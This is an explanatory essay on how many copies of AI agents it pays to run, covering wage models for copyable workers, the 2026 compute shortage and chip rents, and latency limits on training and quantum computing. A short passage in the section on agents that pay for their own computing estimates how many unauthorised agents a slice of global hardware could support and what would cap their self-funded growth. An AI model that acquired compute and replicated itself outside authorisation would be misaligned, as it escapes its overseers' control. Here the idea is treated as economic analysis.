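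Whitfill and Wu then measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Each experiment had become more expensive because the largest models had grown faster than chip prices fell. Laboratories kept paying for them anyway, as companies do with something they can't replace. On this basis, they estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

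The data are too limited to show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year, and had to assume that research computing was always a third of training computing. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, so they warn that the estimate near zero could be badly wrong. OpenAI used an estimated 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite that estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) and call the attempt to measure σ inconclusive.

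People could be a bottleneck as well as chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives the most that research can speed up when AI does a share α of the tasks (a different α from the one above) with unlimited computing, and people do the rest:

**maximum speed-up = (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))**

Here σ, which must be below 1, measures how well one research task can replace another. If AI can do 95% of the tasks and none can replace another, the limit is 20-fold, the same as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 400-fold, because plenty of AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for a shortage of human work on the others.

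Cunningham and colleagues avoid the question of σ by asking how much each improvement in AI models speeds up the research behind the next one. They measure ability in points on an Epoch AI index. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and the figure has been rising. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation. One of the missing inputs is how much computing laboratories spend on running AI researchers, for which they found no data.

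## When does another copy stop paying for itself?

An operator with enough chips and power still has to decide how many agents to run. The economic rule is to keep adding copies as long as the next one is worth more than it costs to run. If v(n) is the value the nth agent adds in an hour and b is the hourly cost of running it, the best number of agents is the n at which

**v(n) = b**

Each extra agent usually adds less than the one before. The operator gives the most valuable work to the first agents, and more effort on any single task brings diminishing returns. Suppose the nth agent adds 200 ÷ √n dollars an hour. On this invented curve, the 100th agent is worth $20 an hour and the 10,000th is worth $2:

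| | Running cost of $4 an hour | Running cost of $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Agents worth running | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Total value per hour | $20,000 | $40,000 |
| Total cost per hour | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Gain per hour | $10,000 | $20,000 |

Halving the running cost makes four times as many agents worthwhile and doubles the total bill. At $2 an hour, every agent after the 10,000th loses money, even though the first 10,000 are worth an average of $4 an hour each. With 40,000 agents, the average value would fall to $2, the same as the running cost, leaving no net gain.

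The right figure for b depends on who is deciding. A frontier agent costs about $50 an hour at list prices but only $1.30 to $2.60 in hardware. On the curve above, a customer paying $50 would run 16 agents, while a developer counting only $2 an hour for hardware would run 10,000 on the same work. But if the developer's chips are all busy, each agent it runs for itself displaces a paying customer, so the cost is close to the list price. An owner with idle chips has already paid for them, so another agent is worthwhile if it earns slightly more than its electricity costs.

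Employers rarely know how much one more agent adds, so some set a spending limit. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, which would run a frontier agent for about six hours at list prices.

### Workers who can be copied

The economist Robin Hanson applied this rule to whole workers in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He imagines "uploads", computer simulations of particular people's brains that can do the same work as the originals. If an upload is a contract lawyer and the work pays more than she needs to find life worth living, she may agree to be copied, and so may her copies. Each copy adds to the supply of lawyers and pushes the wage down. The copying stops when the wage reaches the lowest level that she, or any other upload in the trade, will accept.

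A few willing uploads are enough for this result, because each can be copied many times. Most human contract lawyers would lose their jobs, even as the copies raised the total number of contract lawyers. The copies wouldn't need savings, since they could borrow the price of their hardware and repay it from their wages. Hanson expected the upload population to grow as fast as people could arrange loans, build the hardware and learn new jobs.

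In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of such uploads, or "ems", Hanson describes the wage in more detail. He told Gizmodo that it would fall to the sum of three costs:

**wage = hardware and running cost + training cost ÷ number of copies + a small premium**

The premium is the amount needed to get a second productive em to compete for the same type of job. Each copy's share of the training cost becomes very small when there are many. If training cost $1 billion and a million copies each worked 10,000 hours, it would add only 10 cents to the hourly wage.

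Hanson (1998), in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*, turned the argument into a model of the whole economy. A later version, Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, assumes that machines can take over human jobs and that factories can supply as many machines as the economy wants. Investors then build machines until each one earns just enough to justify its price:

**yearly earnings = price × (interest rate + yearly rate at which the price is falling)**

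Falling prices matter because a buyer who waits gets the same machine for less. Suppose a machine costs $10,000, interest is 5%, and prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of about 35% a year. To be worth buying now, the machine has to earn about $4,000 a year. Two years later, a new one has to earn only $2,000 a year, and a person doing the same work earns no more than the machine.

With what Hanson calls conservative figures, economic growth rises from 4.3% to 45% a year, and output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Wages halve every two years. People who own a fixed share of the machines and other capital would still grow richer, while those who live on wages alone would not. However, human wages could keep rising if owners valued services that only people can provide. If such services still accounted for 5% of output, the economy would double every 27 months,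 and wages would rise with it.

One critic objected that uploads also buy things, which should raise the demand for labour. Hanson replied in the mailing-list thread *Upload Economics* that his growth model includes this effect and gives the same result. In another post from the discussion, *No AI for Nano*, he accepted that a company with valuable intellectual property could keep wages above the cost of hardware and energy, but only until competitors found substitutes. AI model prices fit this pattern, since closed models sell for many times their hardware cost and open ones for much closer to it.

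Shortages of memory and power keep factories from supplying machines as fast as buyers want them, so the assumption that supply keeps up with demand is the weakest one for the next few years. Until supply catches up, the price of a copy's work can stay well above its running cost.

### Wages when some work stays human

Hanson's exception for human services raises the broader question of how much work machines can't do. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) divides human work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs for each. Machines can do every task below a certain point in the ranking, and that point rises as technology improves. The economy needs all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

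A simple version of the model shows when wages fall. Suppose machines can do a share Φ of the tasks and have K times the total working capacity of people. Each automated task then gets K ÷ Φ units of work, and each human task gets 1 ÷ (1 − Φ). Human work is worth more than machine work as long as the human tasks get less, which is the case when

**Φ < K ÷ (K + 1)**

If machines can do nine times as much work as people, human labour is worth more than machine labour until 90% of tasks are automated. Past that point, the remaining tasks don't need every worker, so some people have to compete with machines, and all wages drop to the cost of having a machine do the same work. With 99 times as much machine work, the threshold is 99%. Adding copies therefore raises wages while people are still needed for some tasks, but teaching the copies new tasks can lower wages. Korinek and Suh describe this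 as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

Wages depend on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks can get. They can rise forever if there is always a large enough supply of harder tasks, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task, however much people save. In simulations where machines reach that point in 5 or 20 years, output grows roughly ten times as fast as usual while wages collapse. In another scenario, AI automates many jobs quickly but leaves a long tail of difficult ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make labour scarce again.

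Society could also reserve some jobs for people, such as priest and judge, and enough of these jobs would keep wages growing. A fixed supply of minerals or other materials would instead lead to stagnation and low wages.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, starts from the assumption that a finite amount of computing can reproduce any kind of human work, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. Machines eventually do all the work that is essential for growth. A worker who does the same work is then worth the computing that he or she saves:

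**wage = price of computing × computing needed to do the same work**

Current figures give a rough estimate of this ceiling for software work. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work, which takes an agent about 0.8 to 8 hours at 35 tokens per second. The ceiling would be roughly $1 to $20 an hour at the hardware cost of a frontier agent, and $40 to $400 at list prices. The second range includes the $120 an hour Ord uses for a human engineer. The calculation combines one model's token counts with another's costs and ignores failures and checking, but it shows that the ceiling depends heavily on the price of computing. Scarce computing keeps human wages up because replacing a person uses chips that could earn a lot elsewhere.

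Restrepo also distinguishes two ways the change could happen. If computing power is the limit, companies automate tasks gradually, total wages rise, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If AI's abilities are the limit, companies automate a task as soon as AI can do it, because the chips are already available, and the workers who did it can suddenly lose much of their income.

In both cases, labour's share of total income eventually falls to almost nothing. Restrepo argues that total wages would still be at least as high as in an economy without AI, because otherwise a group of workers could set up a zone without AI and produce as much as before.

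This argument fails if the zone needs other scarce resources, as Restrepo acknowledges. Electricity is one example. Data centres can afford to pay many times the ordinary price for it, so factories in the AI-free zone would have trouble outbidding them. Restrepo expects AI to expand the supply of energy and land, but that takes time.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, also object that Restrepo's guarantee compares full automation with no automation, so workers could still lose compared with today's partly automated economy. They add that he takes the growth of computing as given, although chips get built only if someone finds it profitable. If automating a task costs much more than paying a person and the cost falls slowly, investors may stop adding computing before machines take over the work. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper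 for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

The paper's example of a task that needs too much computing is now out of date. In 2025, the best AI score on ARC-AGI-2, a test of applying unfamiliar rules, was 16%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the test.

Physical work is more likely to stay with people. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) changes Restrepo's assumptions so that seeing, moving and handling objects take far more computing than mathematics or logic. In this version, if computing stays limited, people keep the essential physical jobs and labour keeps a share of income.

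All these models tie the pay for any work that copies can do to the cost of running a copy. They differ on how much work copies will remain unable to do and how quickly the supply of copies can grow.

### Who went without in 2026

For much of 2026, the supply of computing grew more slowly than demand. The number of tokens processed was rising about tenfold a year, while hardware capacity to serve them was growing 3.4-fold by Epoch AI's May estimate and 4.6-fold by Li's later index. The shortage was most visible at Anthropic. Its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but its spending on computing was not due to double until the following quarter.

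In late March, some of the heaviest users of Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic made sessions count faster towards the limits during peak hours and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had also lowered how much its coding agent thinks by default. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding agent surged.

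The limits mostly affected people on monthly plans. A subscriber pays nothing extra for another agent, so under the marginal rule they should keep adding agents until the next one is worth nothing. The provider pays for every agent, so it has to set a quota. Customers who pay by the token already have a reason to stop earlier. Lennart Heim, a researcher who studies AI computing, told Scientific American that companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep using the product. However, a quota can stop one subscriber's valuable task while another subscriber uses the same chips for something trivial.

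The cost of renting a GPU for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. By autumn, SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, was asking $15 or more an hour for each Nvidia Blackwell chip in small clusters, though it later cut this to $10 to $12 (Parekh, 2026, *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*). A GB300, the newest chip of that generation, costs a large cloud company only about $2.31 an hour to own. At a rent of $11, the hardware for an agent on Claude Fable 5 would cost $6 to $12 an hour instead of $1.30 to $2.60. Most of that difference is a scarcity premium, which goes to whoever already has chips.

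### When cheaper tokens raise the bill

A fall in the price of tokens might seem to reduce the need for chips. It can also increase it, because work that was too expensive for an agent becomes worthwhile. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when total use of the resource goes up. The outcome depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If the price falls by a factor of f,

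**tokens used rise by a factor of f^ε, and spending changes by a factor of f^(ε − 1)**

The curve at the start of this section has an elasticity of 2, so halving the cost quadrupled the number of agents and doubled spending. With a different curve, spending can fall. Suppose the first agent is worth about $10 an hour, and the value of an additional agent drops by $1 for every thousand already running. At a cost of $4 per agent per hour, the company runs 6,000 agents for $24,000 an hour. Halving the cost to $2 raises the number only to 8,000, because the company is running out of useful work, so spending falls to $16,000 an hour.

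The market in 2026 looked more like the first case. Parekh notes that Anthropic's token prices fell by 49% between late August and late November, while the rent for Nvidia's B200 chips rose by 48%. Cheaper tokens evidently didn't leave chips idle. But these figures cover only three months and one company's token prices, and new models or longer tasks could have raised demand at the same time.

*AI adoption and use*, from Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents doubled every month. This is weaker evidence about the effect of price, because the researchers don't pay list prices, but it suggests that a company able to run agents at cost finds work for many more of them.

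The main counterargument is that smaller models will meet much of the demand. Epoch AI expects everyday users to switch to cheaper models as the largest become more expensive, leaving the largest for work such as coding, where the best model is worth a high price. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost 7.5 times as much per output token in May as Kimi K2.6 does. Providers already encourage this switch. ChatGPT by default chooses a model to suit each question, and Anthropic began steering users towards one of its smaller models.

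An agent on Claude Fable 5 needs 30 to 60 times as much hardware as one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If DeepSeek could do half of the Fable agents' work, the total hardware needed would fall by nearly half, and customers could get almost twice as much done on the same chips. Whether the freed chips stay idle depends, again, on how elastic demand is. As long as there is plenty of work worth slightly less than the current price, cheaper models will change which agents run without reducing the demand for chips.

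### The risk of too many agents

Demand could also fall short of what chip buyers expect. Li and Bye estimate that the chips due by the end of 2027 would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if just 20% of their computing power served paying customers at current prices. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion by then.

The gap could close if prices fell by 62% to 81%, or if only 4% to 8% of the computing power served paying customers. At the 40% a year that Zhu found, prices would fall by almost half in the 15 months from October 2026. That would close part of the gap by bringing the total down to between $1.4 and $2.8 trillion.

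Owners need far less than $5 trillion to break even. At $2.31 an hour, the 33 to 40 million chips implied by Li and Bye's estimate would cost about $670 to $810 billion a year to own and run. Revenue of $1 trillion would cover that and leave a modest amount for staff and other expenses. If revenue grew only threefold a year, it would reach about $530 billion, and the chips would lose money. This comparison is somewhat too pessimistic because companies such as Google and Meta also use AI chips to earn money from advertising.

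By late November, early signs of a surplus had appeared. An index of actual rental deals had fallen from its recent peaks by 24% for Nvidia's B300, 16% for the H200 and 9% for the B200, according to Parekh. Anthropic chose not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants at $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate. US rules that block Chinese companies from using chips in Southeast Asia may send more capacity to American buyers. JPMorgan expects shipments of AI chips to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027.

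The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* believe some start-ups rented too many servers. This looks more like an easing shortage than a glut, because rents were still far above the cost of owning a chip, and the B200's rent remained well above its August level.

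Investors still reacted strongly. On 24 November, Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6%, and those of CoreWeave and Nebius, two companies that rent out AI chips, fell 11%. Anthropic, which had gone public days earlier, closed below its offer price. By 4 December its shares were about 45% above that price, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on construction and equipment, so faster growth would depend increasingly on lenders and shareholders, who can change their minds within weeks.

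A glut of chips would increase the number of agents at first. Electricity for a GB300 costs about 17 cents an hour, so an owner who can't rent it out for $11 an hour is still better off accepting $1 than switching it off. Agents would become cheaper, and companies would use them for less valuable work. But owners and their lenders would lose money, so owners would order fewer chips, and growth in the number of agents would slow a year or two later.

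### Agents that pay for their own computing

Hanson's uploads could borrow to buy their hardware because their wages would repay the loan. A group of AI agents could grow in a similar way if its earnings paid for more computing. An agent's hourly earnings are

**e = attempts per hour × success rate × payment per success**

The group covers its costs if e is greater than b, the hourly running cost including tools and checking. If it spends everything it earns on renting chips for the next period, its size changes by

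**next number of agents = current number × e ÷ b**

The growth slows as the agents take on less valuable work. Suppose each agent earns the value of the last one on the earlier curve, 200 ÷ √n dollars an hour, and costs $2 to run:

| Period | Agents | Earnings per agent-hour | Growth in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | $20.00 | 10-fold |
| 2 | 1,000 | $6.32 | 3.2-fold |
| 3 | 3,162 | $3.56 | 1.8-fold |
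| 4 | 5,623 | $2.67 | 1.3-fold |
| 5 | 7,499 | $2.31 | 1.2-fold |

The population levels off at 10,000 agents, the number a profit-seeking operator would choose. Growth stops earlier if the agents' own demand raises the price of chips. If the hourly cost per agent rose by $1 for every 5,000 agents, growth would end at about 4,650, with each agent earning and costing roughly $2.93 an hour.

AI companies already work somewhat like this, though people are in charge. Anthropic's revenue of $65 billion a year is about 1.6 times its spending on computing, even though that spending includes research. It could spend some of the difference on more chips, but it also has to pay staff and other costs. Outside investment lets it grow faster than its earnings allow, as a loan would for Hanson's uploads.

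The same limits apply to unauthorised agents. 1% of the hardware in Li and Bye's estimate could run 300,000 to 1.7 million frontier agents, or 19 million agents using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agents would have to earn more than that computing costs while competing with authorised agents that can do the same work. The more agents of either kind there are, the smaller the surplus left to pay for growth.

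## How do these limits differ from the limits on a single machine?

An operator with more chips, power and money can keep adding copies of a model because separate copies don't have to wait for one another. Waiting between the parts of a single machine limits its size and speed. A coherence limit is a bound on a machine's size or speed that applies as long as all its parts act on the same state. It can arise because signals take time to cross the machine, because processors that share data have to keep its value consistent, or because the components of a quantum computer lose their state through contact with their surroundings.

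### Signal delay

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and a chip running at 2 gigahertz completes two cycles in that time. If every part of a machine must receive a signal from every other part within a time t, the machine can be no wider than the signal speed multiplied by t.

Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, works out what this means for very large computers. A machine that thought at human speed could be about 30,000 kilometres across, the distance light covers in a tenth of a second, before delays slowed it down. A faster machine has to be smaller:

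| Speed of thought | Time for a signal to cross | Largest width |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 seconds | 30,000 km |
| 1,000 times human | 0.1 milliseconds | 30 km |
| 1 million times human | 0.1 microseconds | 30 m |

Doubling a single machine's speed halves its width, which leaves room for only an eighth as much hardware. A compact machine is also hard to cool, because its volume grows faster than its surface. Spreading the parts out solves the cooling problem but lengthens the delays between them. Independent copies avoid this conflict, since an operator can put them wherever cooling is easy.

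Sandberg describes how tightly connected a machine is with a ratio:

**S = width ÷ (signal speed × time of one step)**

S is the number of steps a part completes in the time a signal takes to arrive from the far side. For the human brain it is about 1, since signals travel a tenth of a metre at around 100 metres per second and neurons take about a millisecond per cycle. One of Sandberg's imagined computers is a diamond-like sphere with a radius of 9,000 kilometres, close to the largest that diamond could be and still support its own weight. According to his later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?*, a signal between two random points in a sphere of radius R takes 36R ÷ 35c on average, where c is the speed of light, which gives 31 milliseconds for this sphere. If the components switch in a picosecond, each completes about 31 billion steps in that time, and only components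 within 0.3 millimetres of each other can act together in a single step.

The designer of such a machine can either slow it down or let its parts work more independently. The brain's parts already work independently to some extent. Fast, local systems handle most perception and movement, and slower systems are used when needed. Sandberg conjectures that a much larger mind could have more of these levels, with only the slowest decisions involving the whole mind.

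Sandberg cites the network engineer David Clark, who observed that money can fix a shortage of bandwidth (the amount of data a link carries per second) but not latency, because the speed of light is fixed.

### Agreeing on shared data

Processors that share a memory keep copies of recently used data in small, fast caches. Before one processor changes a value, the others have to discard or update their copies so that they don't keep using the old value. This is called cache coherence. If two processors at opposite ends of a 30-metre hall take turns changing the same value, each handover takes at least 100 nanoseconds, so they can make at most 10 million changes a second, however fast they are.

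Training one model creates a similar problem on a much larger scale. The chips process a batch of text, calculate how each weight should change, and update the weights before they start the next batch. (In training, a batch is an amount of text, not a set of instances.) Developers can divide this work in four ways:

- In data parallelism, groups of chips process different parts of the batch with their own copies of the model.
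- In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of each layer.
- In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers.
- In expert parallelism, different chips hold different experts of a mixture-of-experts model.

Data parallelism requires one exchange of updates per batch, while tensor parallelism requires exchanges at every layer. Under any combination of the four methods, some steps must still run in order, because each layer needs the output of the layer before it and each batch needs the weights from the previous update.

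A larger batch would mean fewer updates, but only up to a point. Each update is an estimate of the best direction in which to change the weights, and more text makes the estimate less noisy. In a common approximation, an update with batch size b achieves this share of the greatest possible improvement:

**1 ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ b)**

At the critical batch size the share is 50%. A batch nine times as large raises it only to 90%.

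### The latency wall in training

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates the largest training run that can finish in a fixed time. It treats a model as L blocks, each with two matrix multiplications. For each update, the chips go through all the blocks forwards to process the text and backwards to work out the changes to the model's weights. One update therefore takes at least 4 × L × t_L, where t_L is the shortest time for one multiplication and the communication it requires.

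By a standard rule for spending computing efficiently, a model with N weights needs about 20N tokens of training text. With b tokens in each batch, that takes 20N ÷ b updates. The whole run therefore lasts at least

**(20N ÷ b) × 4 × L × t_L**

If the developer has a time t, the largest possible model has

**N = b × t ÷ (80 × L × t_L)**

Training takes six operations per weight for each token, or 120 × N² operations in total, so the largest run grows with the square of b × t ÷ (L × t_L).

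Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 100 blocks, a batch of 4 million tokens and a run of three months. They set t_L at 9 microseconds, because even a small multiplication took about 4.5 microseconds on Nvidia's A100 and the network adds a similar delay. Each update therefore takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so the run has time for at most 2.2 billion updates. The largest model has about 440 trillion weights, and training it takes about 2 × 10^31 operations. The calculation squares its inputs, so the result could be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

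Other problems appear well before this wall:

| Size of a three-month run | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 × 10^28 operations | On H100s, moving data starts to leave chips idle |
| 3 × 10^30 operations | Latency leaves chips idle even with excellent links |
| 2 × 10^31 operations | No number of chips can finish in time |

The middle figure is lower than the last because keeping every chip busy requires sending many small pieces of the batch through the layers one after another. This triples the shortest time per update, and squaring that factor of three gives a factor of nine.

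Limited bandwidth makes a run more expensive but doesn't prevent it. Utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so doubling a run's speed takes about 2.5 to 2.8 times as many chips. Once latency limits the speed, adding chips doesn't make the run any faster.

Developers would probably run out of money before they reached the latency limit. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10^30 operations would cost over a trillion dollars, and a run at the limit would cost about 20 times as much. Better hardware could cut latency perhaps tenfold, which would raise the limit 100-fold. A run that lasted twice as long could be four times as large.

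### Larger batches and longer distances

The assumed batch size now looks too low. DeepSeek-V3 used batches of up to 63 million tokens, 16 times the assumed size. With everything else unchanged, that would raise the limit about 250-fold. However, the full formula also divides the limit by the ratio of a model's total weights to its active ones, which is about 18 for DeepSeek-V3. Most of the gain therefore disappears if only such sparse models can use very large batches.

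More recent experiments also suggest that batches can keep growing. *Power Lines* (2025) finds that the critical batch size rises as a power of the amount of training text, with an exponent that Epoch AI puts at roughly one half. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) derives the same square-root rule for runs with a fixed batch size, which should be two thirds of the critical size at the end of training. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a new formula to many runs and matches earlier findings on the critical batch size. Under the square-root rule, a run with 100 times as much text needs 10 times as many sequential updates, compared with about 22 times as many under Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's more conservative rule.

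Larger batches also let developers train one model across distant sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. The run would take 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 operations, about 100 times as many as the training run for Grok 4, the largest at the time. With 1.1 billion tokens in each batch, the sites would have nearly 5 seconds to process a batch before they had to exchange updates.

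A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the network's 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Sending the updates for a model with 72 trillion weights takes longer, so the plan uses links of 6 million gigabits per second, which cut the whole exchange to about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchange, the run would last at most 5% longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

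Distance matters little because the sites communicate only once per batch, while the exchanges at every layer stay inside each site. A developer who can't get 10 gigawatts in one place could therefore combine power from several, which weakens the case that local power shortages will limit training. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses until those reach several gigawatts, because a network of sites is harder to build and has more points of failure.

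### Training with fewer updates

Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for an exchange after every batch. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model of DeepSeek-V3's size this way would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Training would require about 235,000 updates, and each would take eight days to send.

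DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets participants exchange updates much less often. Each participant trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps, then sends the total change in its weights. The system combines these changes, and each participant continues training from the result. Participants can also send only the largest changes, or round the changes to a few bits.

The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so training is less efficient. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to reach the same performance. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that training with that many participants would be possible, though much less efficient.

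Several groups have now trained models this way. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 72 billion weights trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 participants contributed at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, and anyone with the hardware could join or leave. They computed for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging updates compressed more than 146-fold, so the chips were busy about 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, participants needed 8.3 minutes per exchange for a model a seventh as large.

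The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, but it did better than the finished model on some other tests. The comparison is weak evidence of how much slow links reduce a model's quality, because the two models were also trained on different data and LLaMA-2 dates from 2023.

Participants in a shared training run don't need hardware that can hold the whole model. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day run in which 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights. Each contributor held only part of the model.

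Training runs over the internet are still small. Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Grok 4's total. Epoch AI found that the computing used in internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall, but it doubts that volunteers can assemble enough chips to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days. Like replication, internet training therefore seems likely to be limited by hardware before it is limited by communication.

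Looser synchronisation also helps inside large data centres, where the main problem is chip failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million has a failure every 26 seconds. In ordinary training, one failure can stop every chip. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind, compares this problem to a trade-off in databases. When parts of a database lose contact with each other, it can't guarantee both that every part has the same data and that the system keeps working.

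Google DeepMind's solution is to divide the chips into groups called learners. A coordinating program combines their changes one piece of the model at a time. It waits briefly for slow learners but goes ahead without those that have failed, and they catch up later. Simulations show how much of the chips' time would go on useful work:

| Chips | All in step | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 88% | 98% |
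| 600,000 | 69% | 94% |
| 1.2 million | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 40% | 80% |

When all chips train in step, doubling the cluster from 1.2 million to 2.4 million chips raises the number doing useful work only from about 700,000 to 960,000. When the chips are split into eight learners, that number rises from 1.1 million to 1.9 million. In training experiments with simulated failures, a model with 5 billion weights scored about the same under both methods. Google DeepMind tested models with up to 9 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

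### Decoherence in quantum computers

Coherence has a different meaning in quantum computing. A qubit, the quantum version of a bit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and describing n qubits together can take 2^n numbers. Quantum algorithms depend on precise relationships between these numbers. In a process called decoherence, heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb these relationships, and the qubits gradually lose the state that the calculation needs.

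Useful algorithms can need billions of operations. If each operation goes wrong with probability p, a calculation with G operations finishes without an error with probability (1 − p)^G. At an error rate of 0.1%, a calculation with 1,000 operations succeeds 37% of the time, but one with 10,000 succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts.

Engineers can protect a qubit by spreading its state over many physical qubits, since quantum mechanics doesn't allow them to copy an unknown state as a backup. The machine repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits without reading the protected state, and uses mismatches to locate errors. Each correction erases information and so gives off some heat, as Landauer's bound requires. Sandberg notes that quantum computers at first seemed unable to correct errors, because their operations have to be reversible and correcting errors is irreversible.

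The extra qubits also make errors. Below a threshold error rate, adding more of them makes the protected qubit more reliable. Above it, they introduce errors faster than the machine can remove them. For the surface code, a widely studied scheme with a threshold of around 1%, a common approximation of the error rate per round is

**0.1 × (p ÷ threshold)^((d + 1) ÷ 2)**

where d measures the size of the code, which takes 2d² − 1 physical qubits. The table shows how many of them one protected qubit needs:

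| Target error rate | If physical errors are 0.1% | If physical errors are 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 97 | 1,457 |
| 1 in 10 million | 241 | 3,041 |
| 1 in a billion | 449 | 5,617 |

The error rates in both columns are below the threshold, but the machine with the higher rate needs more than 12 times as many qubits. Making each qubit more reliable can therefore help far more than building extra ones. In 2024, Google researchers showed the effect on their Willow chip, where each increase in the size of the code roughly halved the error rate. The largest code used about 100 physical qubits to protect one logical qubit.

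### Comparing the limits

Today's AI agents run on ordinary chips, so decoherence doesn't affect them. The comparison still shows how differently a machine can fail when it grows beyond its limit.

| | More copies | Signal delay | Training one model | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the limit bounds | Number of agents at a given speed | Size of a machine at a given speed | Computing in a run of fixed length | Length of a reliable calculation |
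| Wall or rising bill | Rising bill | Wall | Bill for bandwidth and failures, wall for latency | Wall above the error threshold, bill below it |
| What money buys | More chips and power, after a delay | Denser hardware, but not faster light | Bandwidth, and a limited cut in latency | More and better qubits |
| What more time allows | New factories and power plants | A larger machine that thinks more slowly | Four times the computing in twice the time | Nothing by itself, since qubits decay |
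| Does splitting help? | The copies are already separate | Yes, if the parts can work loosely | Yes, with some loss of efficiency | Rarely |
| What happens beyond the limit | Agents wait or slow down | Parts wait or use old information | Extra chips sit idle | The answer becomes noise |

The greatest practical difference is that splitting a quantum computer makes it far less powerful, while agents with independent tasks can be split between data centres without reducing the work they do. Two data centres that each run a million such agents do as much work as one that runs two million. Describing two separate 50-qubit computers, however, takes at most 2 × 2^50 numbers, while describing one 100-qubit computer can take 2^100, about 560 trillion times as many.

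A rack running too many agents slows down but still produces correct output, whereas a quantum computer with too many errors finishes on time but gives a useless answer.

### Where the contrast blurs

A single running copy of a large model is a synchronised machine, because its chips have to exchange results at every layer. Suppose an operator split the chips running Llama 3 70B between Texas and New York, where a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel one way. If each of the model's 320 exchanges per token had to cross that distance, one token would take at least 4 seconds. If each city instead held half the layers, the signal would cross only twice per token, and the delay alone would limit the model to 40 tokens per second. To run more copies, an operator therefore builds more of these tightly connected machines, each usually no larger than a rack. The need for coherence within each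 machine limits its speed, but not how many machines an operator can build.

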